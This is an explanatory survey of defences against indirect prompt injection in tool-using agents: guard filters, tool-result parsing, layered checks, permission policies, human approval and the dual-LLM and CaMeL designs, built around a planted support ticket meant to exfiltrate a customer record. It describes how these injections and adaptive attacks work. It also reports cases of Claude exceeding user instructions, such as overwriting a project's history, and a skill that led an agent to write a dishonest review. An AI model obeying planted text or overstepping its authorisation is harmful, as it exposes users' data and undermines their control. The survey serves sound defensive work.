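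| Filter | Unsafe calls missed, AgentHarm | Unsafe calls missed, AgentDojo | Safe calls flagged, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19% | 78% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 15% | 98% | 1% |
| Safiron | 68% | 44% | 23% |
| ShieldAgent | 4% | 3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 4% | 0% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 3% | 11% | 7% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two chat filters, catch most unsafe calls when the user's request is itself harmful, because the harm is visible in the words. When planted text leads an agent to misuse an ordinary tool, Llama Guard 3 misses more than three quarters of the unsafe calls and Qwen3Guard misses nearly all of them. A developer who connects a chat filter to the tool links may therefore gain very little protection.

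GPT-4o and ShieldAgent have the opposite problem of flagging too many safe calls. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but it flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that planted text anywhere in the history was often enough to get a call flagged, even when the call had nothing to do with that text. If the support agent reads ticket 4821, ignores the planted request and looks up the customer who really was charged twice, a filter like this might well block the lookup.

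TS-Guard, the researchers' own filter, has the best balance. They trained it to answer three questions about each call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and whether the call itself is safe. But it still flagged almost half the safe calls in AgentHarm. Its excellent results on ASB probably overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar tools, because some of its training data came from other sections of ASB.

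*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later retested TS-Guard and found that it wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe actions and missed 25.3% of unsafe ones. That is a high miss rate for a filter that was among the best in its own paper. The retest used a different mix of tests, and it wasn't fully independent because the two papers share an author and some test data.

Zheng and colleagues' filter, also called StepGuard, classified 95.7% of the AgentDojo calls correctly, slightly more than GPT-5.4, although it is small enough to run cheaply. It classified only 73.8% of the AgentHarm calls correctly, compared with 82.2% for Llama Guard 3. A chat filter can therefore still be the better choice when the danger is a malicious user.

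### The same call in a different context

These filters struggle with planted text because the unsafe call often looks like a safe one. In an example from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays the right vendor the right amount. The payment is unsafe only because the user never authorised it.

A direct test of this used pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe, a benchmark of complete records of what an agent read and did during a task. Both trajectories in a pair had the same messages and the same final call. They differed only in that one left out some of the called tool's definition, and this difference determined whether the call was safe. Three filter models scored both versions. A filter that understood the difference should have scored the unsafe version higher, but none did so more often than chance. On other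 pairs, where one trajectory contained openly harmful content, the same filters scored the unsafe one higher over 70% of the time.

The filters also do badly on TraceSafe as a whole. Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1, which averages a filter's performance on safe and unsafe trajectories on a scale from 0 to 100. If half the trajectories are safe, a filter that labels everything safe scores about 33. Qwen3Guard scored 34.7, Llama Guard 3 scored 48.6, and AgentDoG, which its developers trained on agent trajectories, scored 44.7.

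The missing information was present inside the filter models. Jiao and Anderson could pick the unsafe version in up to 94% of pairs by examining the numbers that a model computes internally before it produces a verdict. They then trained a simple classifier, TACIT, on these internal states, and its best version for one model scored 86.5 on TraceSafe. When they left TraceSafe out of the training data, the score fell to 48.3, almost exactly Llama Guard 3's score. Nobody has yet shown that a filter can use this internal information to recognise kinds of misuse that were missing from its training data.

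StepGuard's developers tried to use the training data to teach the filter to take context into account. Their software generates a trajectory in which an agent takes an unsafe action, then rewinds to just before that action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task in a different way. Because all three versions share the same history, the filter has to learn to judge the action itself. The developers also added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the filter wouldn't learn to treat particular tools as dangerous. These extra examples raised its score on the AgentHarm calls from 69.2 to 75.2.

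This is a sensible way to train a filter for the ticket case. The filter would have to learn that sending an email is fine after "forward this invoice to the customer" and suspicious after "summarise this ticket". But all the trajectories came from a simulation and were labelled by other language models, and an operator's real tools and customers may be quite different.

### What happens after an alarm

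An agent can continue its task after a false alarm. Mou and colleagues compared two ways of using TS-Guard with an agent running on GPT-4o. One stopped the run when the filter raised an alarm. The other, which they call TS-Flow, sent the filter's explanation back to the agent, which could then choose a different action.

On AgentDojo, both versions reduced the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) from 56% to about 1%. The agent completed 27% of users' tasks with no filter, 21% with the stopping rule, and 43% with feedback. Both versions used TS-Guard, but the stopping version also had a separate classifier that screened incoming text, so how they respond to alarms may not explain the whole difference.

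The agent completed more tasks with feedback than without any filter because the planted text had been distracting it from the user's task, and it could return to that task once it was told about the attack. In another test, with planted text from ASB, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full explanation, but 26% of the time when it received only a safety rating.

RAIL Guard's repair step works similarly. Verma and colleagues checked whether agents responded to a blocked call by trying a different unsafe one, and none of the 31 revised plans did. This is encouraging, but with so few revisions, the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

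Zheng and colleagues also measured their filter, StepGuard, in use. On average across AgentDojo and a newer benchmark called AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate by 77%, while the share of completed tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Results differed widely between the two benchmarks, with attacks succeeding 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, StepGuard reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

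Developers can partly choose how to balance task completion against security. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the training to give more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the filter was getting wrong more often. On AgentDyn, this raised task completion from 60.0% with the standard method to 66.7%, and attack success from 9.0% to 9.3%. Most companies would probably accept that for an agent that schedules meetings, but the extra 0.3 points might be too much risk for one that can transfer money.

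### Passing on only the data the task needs

A filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has to recognise an attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a way to avoid some of that difficulty by rewriting tool results. Tools often return much more than the agent needs, and planted text tends to be in the part it doesn't need.

Before a tool runs, the method asks a language model what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense. After the tool returns, the model extracts only the data that fits. For example, if the support agent needs a customer's email address, it receives only the address. The phone number, description and free-text comments are left out, along with any instructions hidden in the comments.

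This works less well when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which a model processes the tool result and the harness checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the harness either rejects the result or has a model remove the passage that caused the call.

They tested both steps together on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives the attack success rate for the strongest of the three standard attacks they tried.

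| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, both steps | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Almost no attacks succeeded, but the agents became much less useful. Qwen3 completed 44 of the 97 tasks, down from 81. Much of this drop came from the second step, because Qwen3 often mistook ordinary data for something that would trigger a tool and deleted information the task required.

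Extraction alone reduced task completion less than using both steps. When Qwen3 could use the full conversation to decide what to extract, it completed 70 tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.69% of the time on average. That average counts runs without any attack as zero, so the rate for the strongest attack could be close to 3%. For many applications, extraction alone still looks better than using both steps. However, the results depend on the model. In the same setting, Llama 3.1 completed 25 tasks, compared with 48 with no defence.

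Summarising ticket 4821 requires the whole ticket, so the first step, extraction, can't remove much. The second step might catch the planted request, because summarising shouldn't lead to a tool call. But if the staff member had asked the agent to resolve the ticket, nearly every genuine complaint would also lead to a tool call, and the method would delete what customers wrote.

Yu and colleagues also point out an attack that their method doesn't stop. If a user asks the agent to pay Doctor John and a planted line gives a false email address for him, the extraction step would pass the attacker's address on as the data the task needs. This is because the address has the right format and the payment tool is the right one.

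### Adding a second filter

If one filter misses a tenth of attacks, it seems natural to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two filters miss the same attacks. Suppose either filter can block a call, their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two filters that each miss 10% of cases will both miss 1% if their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they fail on exactly the same cases (ρ = 1). In the last case, the second filter adds cost and false alarms without catching anything the first one misses.

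Vendors rarely publish these correlations, so a buyer can't reliably estimate how often two filters will both miss an attack by multiplying their advertised miss rates. Two filters that look for suspicious wording will probably both miss an email like EchoLeak's, which avoided such wording.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* is one of the few sources with relevant measurements, though it concerns users who try to extract weapons information from a chatbot rather than attacks through tools. Anthropic tested pairs of filters on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to defeat the safeguards. Two language models trained as classifiers gave fairly similar scores, and combining them helped only modestly. Combining one of them with a probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal state, worked substantially better. The probe's scores were less correlated with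 the classifier's, even though both had learned from the same kind of data, and the probe took almost no compute to run.

This suggests choosing a second filter that works differently from the first, even if it is weaker on its own. But an application developer who uses a commercial model through an API normally can't access its internal state, so only the model's provider can add a probe.

LlamaFirewall, an open-source system from 2025, was an early attempt to combine different kinds of checks for agents. It uses a small classifier to detect injections in incoming text and a language model to review the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. Either can stop the run. When Mou and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 56% to 3%, while task completion fell only from 27% to 24%.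 On ASB's indirect injections, the same combination cut attack success from 80% to 19%. Mou and colleagues didn't report what each part achieved alone, so we can't tell how much combining them added. But the gap between 3% and 19% shows that a result for a stack of filters on one set of attacks may not hold for another.

Extra filters also add to the false alarms that accumulate over a long task. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, 40 independent checks will interrupt 33% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). An agent that makes 20 tool calls reaches 40 checks with only one filter, if that filter runs before and after each call.

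Anthropic's two-stage production system limits this problem because an alarm from the first stage, the probe, only sends the exchange on to the classifier. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier, and the combined score then determines whether the system blocks the exchange. In a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Running the filters in sequence saves money and reduces false alarms, but an attack the probe doesn't flag never reaches the classifier, so the system loses some of the protection that two independent filters would give.

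### Joining the input and the output

Two separate filters can miss something that one filter with more context would catch. Testers got past Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output classifiers with requests whose pieces looked harmless individually, and with answers in coded language that made sense only next to the question. The exchange classifier receives both the question and the answer, so it may be able to connect them.

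To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that would work on all eight questions in a set about weapons. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 20% chance of two or fewer. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the authors doubt that this affected the comparison much. The explanation of why the exchange classifier should work better seems more convincing than the numbers.

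TS-Guard and StepGuard evaluate a tool call together with the user's request and the earlier steps, whereas AWS's sample code checks each argument on its own. The wider context probably also helps explain why these two filters do better than chat filters on planted text. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from giving one filter the full context than from adding a second one that checks the same fragment.

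### Attackers who try again

A filter's catch rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can send a support desk as many tickets as they like. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

A second filter with the same catch rate lowers that chance to 12% if the misses are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the chance is still 74%. So whether layering works against a persistent attacker depends heavily on this correlation, which operators usually don't know.

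Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either side. Sending the same rejected email 50 times achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each rejection will do better than the formula implies. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may ignore the planted text, as Irarrázaval's assistant did with thousands of emails.

An October 2025 study got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting its attacks to each one, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own tests of defences for web agents, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

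This changes how to interpret the low attack success rates earlier in this section. Yu and colleagues used three standard, public attacks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attackers. A rate of 1% on AgentDojo therefore shows that a filter stops known attacks. This is useful, since most of the planted text that Google found on the public web was crude, but it is little evidence of how the filter would perform against someone who has a copy of it and a week to work on breaking it.

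### Is a high catch rate good enough?

Anthropic's researchers accept that no defence is perfectly robust, but they argue that each layer makes a successful attack slower, more expensive and less rewarding. Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the system with separate classifiers, which took 27 hours each on average. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. They found none against the final production system in roughly 1,700 hours, though one attack that worked on most of the questions took only 30 hours.

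Evading the filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the successful techniques reduced Claude's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The production system requires little extra computation and refuses very few harmless queries, so there is little reason to go without it. Even so, experts outside the paid programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find attacks that worked on every question against an intermediate version.

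Simon Willison has long objected that a high catch rate isn't enough in security, where blocking only 99% of SQL injections would be unacceptable. Stopping 95% or even 99% of attacks would be impressive in most areas of machine learning, but an attacker will look for the attacks that a filter misses and then use them repeatedly.

The defenders' argument is strongest in the setting they studied. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs many detailed and accurate answers, so lower accuracy is a serious obstacle. They also have to use an account, which the provider can close if it notices their attempts.

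Much less of it carries over to ticket 4821. The thief needs only one email with one customer's record, and a model that has become worse at science can still send it. Submitting another ticket is free and may not require an account. The thief gets less feedback than Anthropic's testers, since a failed ticket produces at most an ordinary reply, but can easily recognise success when the record arrives.

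Willison's objection therefore seems right for an agent that can read strangers' messages, look up private data and send email anywhere. A filter on its tool links would still be worth installing, because it would stop many crude attacks with modest overhead, but it wouldn't justify giving the agent all three abilities. A fixed rule that blocks email to unknown addresses, or a design such as CaMeL that prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the ticket wouldn't help the thief.

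## What do permission rules at the tool boundary add?

A permission rule determines whether an agent may make a particular call, given who it is working for, the task, the tool and record involved, and where the data will go. A content filter estimates only whether text looks harmful. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

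In the ticket 4821 example, the text of the email call contains little that a filter would flag, but a permission rule can use other facts. The staff member asked only for a summary, the record belongs to someone other than the customer who opened the ticket, and the company doesn't have the address on file. Each of these is a good reason to refuse the call, and the thief can't change any of them by rewording the ticket.

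Such a rule would also block some legitimate emails, like an invoice a customer wants sent to a new accountant. But this mistake is easier to handle than a filter's false alarm, because the support desk knows in advance which emails the rule will block and can add the accountant's address after checking it.

### Fewer tools and narrower credentials

The simplest restriction is to leave out tools that the agent doesn't need. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which is to give each program and user only the privileges that the job requires. An agent that summarises tickets needs the ticket tool but not the lookup or email tools. Without those two, it can't send anyone a customer's record, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

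Giving a model fewer tools may also reduce ordinary mistakes. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.2 out of 100 on tasks with one available tool and 62.3 on tasks with seven, although the tasks with more tools may have been harder in other ways.

If the agent also has to answer tickets, the company can restrict what each tool reaches. It needs to limit email to the customer who opened the ticket, and the lookup tool to that customer's record. The email limit alone isn't enough, because the thief could open a ticket and ask for the stolen record in the reply. Together, the two limits would stop the theft, unless the thief can open a ticket in someone else's name.

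Lists of allowed destinations have a similar weakness. In the EchoLeak and Superhuman attacks, data left through services on approved domains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more precise check. Before the company's coding agent uploads code, the check determines whether the destination repository is public, private or trusted, because the same upload may be routine for one repository and a leak for another.

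### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to combinations of abilities. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta proposes a rule that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

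The support agent has all three properties. The company could let it read only messages from trusted senders, but that would make it useless for a support desk. The company could instead withhold customer records, or restrict email to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked. If an agent only writes summaries, the company can remove its email access without making it less useful.

An agent can also switch between permitted combinations during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

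Developers applying the rule can miscount the properties. Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email, yet the EchoLeak attack got data out through an image that the display program loaded. Someone who looked only at Copilot's tools might have counted two properties instead of three. Starting a new session doesn't necessarily remove untrusted text, since planted instructions can survive in an agent's saved notes.

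Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in an answer. A support agent without email access could still write a misleading summary because of text in the ticket.

### A policy engine at the gateway

A company can enforce these limits with a policy engine, software outside the model that allows or denies tool calls by fixed rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), administrators write rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, or in ordinary language that is automatically converted to Cedar. The engine attaches to a gateway between agents and tools and checks each request before the tool runs. A security team can therefore change a rule without changing the agent's code.

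AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The rule names the tool and the gateway, and its condition comes down to this:

```
principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
context.input.amount < 500
```

This condition blocks a refund of exactly $500, although the stated requirement allows it. The mistake is harmless in a documentation page, but the opposite mistake would allow unintended payments. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, though, so a test with an affected amount will find it.

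The rule also can't refer to the user's task. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an AgentCore rule can refer to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the arguments of the call. A rule could restrict the support agent's email to certain addresses, but it couldn't allow an email when the staff member asked for one and refuse the same email when they asked for a summary. A developer could partly work around this by running summaries through a separate gateway that has no email tool.

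In June, AWS began allowing these rules to use Bedrock's filters. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's account of the feature, explains that the policy compares the filters' scores with thresholds and allows or denies the request, so the developer no longer has to write that step into the harness.

Combining a permission rule with a filter suits the support agent well. A rule could block all email to addresses the company hasn't approved, while a filter checks the remaining emails for personal data. The filter would still make mistakes, but they would only matter for emails to approved addresses.

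However, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine intercepts agent traffic that goes through AgentCore's gateways, so it doesn't check actions that bypass them. If the support agent also had a shell and open network access, it could probably run a script to send the customer's record without calling the email tool. Toyoda and colleagues' study of runtime controls found many such gaps in a gateway's coverage.

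The company therefore has to close the other paths too, by blocking direct network connections and keeping the mail server's password where only the gateway can use it. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly recommends checking each call's target, arguments and calling identity against the approved scope, and separately enforcing limits on files, networks and identities. If the check times out, the harness should refuse the action.

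### When an allowed tool receives an attacker's argument

Permission to use a payment tool is dangerous if it covers payments to anyone. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and text planted elsewhere names a different account to pay. The agent needs the payment tool for this task, and the theft would also be for $100, so only the recipient distinguishes it from the requested payment.

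In ToolFence, a separate language model converts the user's request into permissions for that task before the agent reads any outside content. Each permission specifies a tool, its effect, how many times it can be used and the allowed source of each sensitive argument. For example, a recipient might have to match a value in the user's request exactly, or come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. Arguments that don't affect security can have any value.

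Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions. It allows a call only if

right stage ∧ right tool and effect ∧ valid arguments ∧ uses left > 0,

where ∧ means "and". Li and colleagues represent this as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are in place. Making the payment uses up its token, so the agent can't pay the same bill twice. Tool results can supply values for arguments, but they can't create tokens, and neither can the tool descriptions that an outside supplier writes.

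If the initial permissions omit something the agent legitimately needs, another language model reviews the proposed call and can grant a limited permission for it.

The table shows the results for an agent running on Qwen3-max. The task completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ToolFence |
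|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Planted text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Planted text and altered memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without the argument checks. Removing the option to grant extra permissions hardly changed attack success, at 4.8%, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. The argument checks therefore provide much of the security, but a fixed list of permissions blocks too much legitimate work.

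In another experiment, the researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls. Permissions that named only the tool let 89% of them through, while complete permissions let through five (1.75%). The improvement might be smaller in practice, because the researchers had added calls designed to break the stage and usage limits.

All five failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number came from an approved source, so checking its origin couldn't catch the fraud. A permission to reply to "the address in the ticket" would have the same problem, because the thief wrote the ticket.

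AgentLAB's attacks exploit a different weakness by spreading instructions over several records. A harmful action then looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission. With Llama 3.3 70B, 38.3% of these attacks succeeded despite ToolFence. An attacker who knew how the system worked would probably concentrate on the reviewing model. Li and colleagues' main tests use fixed sets of attacks not adapted to ToolFence, so the score of zero on AgentDojo needs the same caution as a filter's low score there.

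The extra work also takes time. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, the average rose from 6.3 seconds to 10.3.

### Rules that the user confirms

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also derives rules from the user's request, but lets the user edit them before the agent calls any tool. The agent's model proposes which web domains, file paths and commands the task needs. The operator's own rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, take priority over any rules the model or user adds. During the task, ClawGuard allows calls that match a permitted pattern, blocks calls that match a forbidden one, and refers the rest to the user.

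The researchers tested ClawGuard with five models in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Attacks planted in the text of web pages and files succeeded at most 6.2% of the time even without ClawGuard, so those tests provide little evidence about the rules. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions and skills succeeded more often. On average across the five models, ClawGuard reduced attack success from 34% to 8% on SkillInject, from 38% to 11% on MCPTox and from 23% to 5% on MCPSecurityBench.

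These results assume that every request for approval is refused. On separate tests of web, operating-system and coding work, the agent kept 87.4% of its normal task completion under that policy. It kept 95.1% if the user could approve up to three calls per task. But Zhao and colleagues ran no attacks with a user approving calls, so the low attack rates should be compared with the 87.4% figure. A user who approves everything might lose some of the protection.

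Some attacks succeeded without any forbidden tool call. For example, a skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to skip the review and give a high score to sites about sustainable energy. The agent used its tools as expected and produced a dishonest review. A permission rule could not have blocked this, but a reader or a content check might detect that the review is missing.

The quality of the rules also depends on the model that proposes them. In tests with suspicious skills from a public collection, the weakest model resisted 66% of attempts to gain extra privileges when ClawGuard was on, up from 11% without it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to that model's imprecise rules and skill inspections. An operator could perhaps use a stronger model to write the rules than the one that runs the agent.

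Naik and colleagues describe three checks in their benchmark as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs all three, so they work more like a filter with a language model as judge. The checks are for invalid arguments, missing tool calls and unnecessary ones. If a call fails, the agent receives feedback and can retry twice before the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

With these checks, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 handled 457 of the 580 scenarios correctly, up from 429. It succeeded in 30 scenarios it had previously failed and failed two it had previously handled correctly. But most of the scenarios were ordinary office tasks without any attack or fault, and the main results don't include an attack success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both generated the scenarios and graded the answers. The experiment suggests that checking calls before they run can catch an agent's own mistakes,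 but it provides little evidence about whether this prevents theft.

### Human approval

ClawGuard and the Rule of Two both rely on people for some of the difficult cases. Toolkits make this easy. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK pauses the run and returns its saved state, and the application resumes the run after someone approves or rejects the call. The approval step works only if the person considers each request.

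Anthropic's data suggests that many people don't review permission prompts carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of the prompts, and by August the company put the figure at 97%. Those rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

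The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also used the results to support its decision to make an automated alternative the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

People also avoid prompts by giving the agent broad permissions, and the permission system then protects almost nothing, even when it works correctly. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or Node, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

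Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about coding preferences rather than safety. Still, the difference in rejection rates gives some support to ClawGuard's approach of asking the user to confirm a set of rules at the start, when they are still thinking about the task.

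Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, combines rules with a classifier. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing those in the project. For most other actions, the classifier judges whether the user authorised them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in a file can't directly influence the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

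The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them, according to the March report. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. When Anthropic left out the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This suggests that a classifier needs the user's request to judge a call, but may misjudge what a vague request permits.

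Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A support desk could limit human review by using rules for routine actions. The harness could block lookups of other customers' records, send replies to known addresses automatically, and require a staff member's approval only when an email would go to a new address. Approval requests might then come a few times a week instead of dozens of times a day, and each could show the recipient next to the task the staff member gave the agent.

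## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

A permission rule checks a call after the model has proposed it. Several research groups have tried to intervene earlier by having the agent choose which tools to call before it reads anything a stranger could have written. An instruction hidden in a ticket then could not add a call. This works well for tasks the model can plan without the data, such as summarising ticket 4821. It works much less well for a request to "deal with" the ticket, because the right actions depend on what the ticket says.

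### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Willison assumes the quarantined model could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

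Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. When the privileged model instructs it to, the controller displays the summary to the user, without ever giving the privileged model the text of the email or the summary.

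Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts a text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on, because a word like "invoice" can't contain a new instruction.

The pattern guarantees that planted text can't make the privileged model call a tool, as long as users don't paste an attacker's text into their own requests and no programming mistake lets the quarantined model's free text reach the privileged one. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because every new feature could introduce such a mistake.

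Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a different weakness, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only the name of the variable that holds the address, and sends the document there. The attacker can therefore redirect the document by choosing one argument, without choosing the tool.

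### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a way to check the arguments. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and records which values each new value came from. An address extracted from an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too.

According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. A policy for email might allow trusted recipients and ask the user about any others.

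The split also has a privacy benefit. Only the privileged model has to be good at planning, so the quarantined model could be a small one on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger model would then never receive the user's emails.

### Ticket 4821 under CaMeL

When the staff member asks for a summary of ticket 4821, the privileged model receives only that request and the tool descriptions. It might write this program:

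```python
ticket = read_ticket(ticket_id="4821")
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Summarise this ticket: {ticket}", output_schema=str
)
show_user(summary)
```

1. The interpreter fetches the ticket and labels it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the whole ticket, including the planted request to email another customer's record. It may try to obey, but without tools it can only change what it writes.
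3. The interpreter shows the summary to the staff member.

The program contains no customer lookup and no email call, and the ticket can't add either one. The theft therefore fails even if the developer hasn't written any policies.

The problem is harder if the staff member asks the agent to send the customer the account details requested in the ticket. The program has to look up a customer, extract an address from the ticket and send an email. Text planted in the ticket can supply another customer's name and the thief's address, and every call will still be part of the plan.

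Suppose the company has labelled each customer record as readable only by its staff and that customer. The thief is not a permitted reader, so a policy that checks the recipient against the label would block the email or refer it to the staff member. Without such a policy, the interpreter would send the record.

CaMeL doesn't prevent a false summary. Whoever wrote the ticket could make the quarantined model claim that the company had promised a £500 refund, and the staff member might then pay it. The summary could also contain an image address like the one in EchoLeak. The address could leak little in this program, because the quarantined model has read only the ticket, but the risk would be greater in a program that summarised the ticket together with the customer's record.

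### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls have to follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Text from a tool can affect which branch the program takes at an "if", but it can't add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter enforces the developer's policies on every call, though how useful this is depends on the policies.

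The trusted information includes tool descriptions, so a malicious description could still influence the plan. The user's request is trusted as well, including anything the user has pasted into it.

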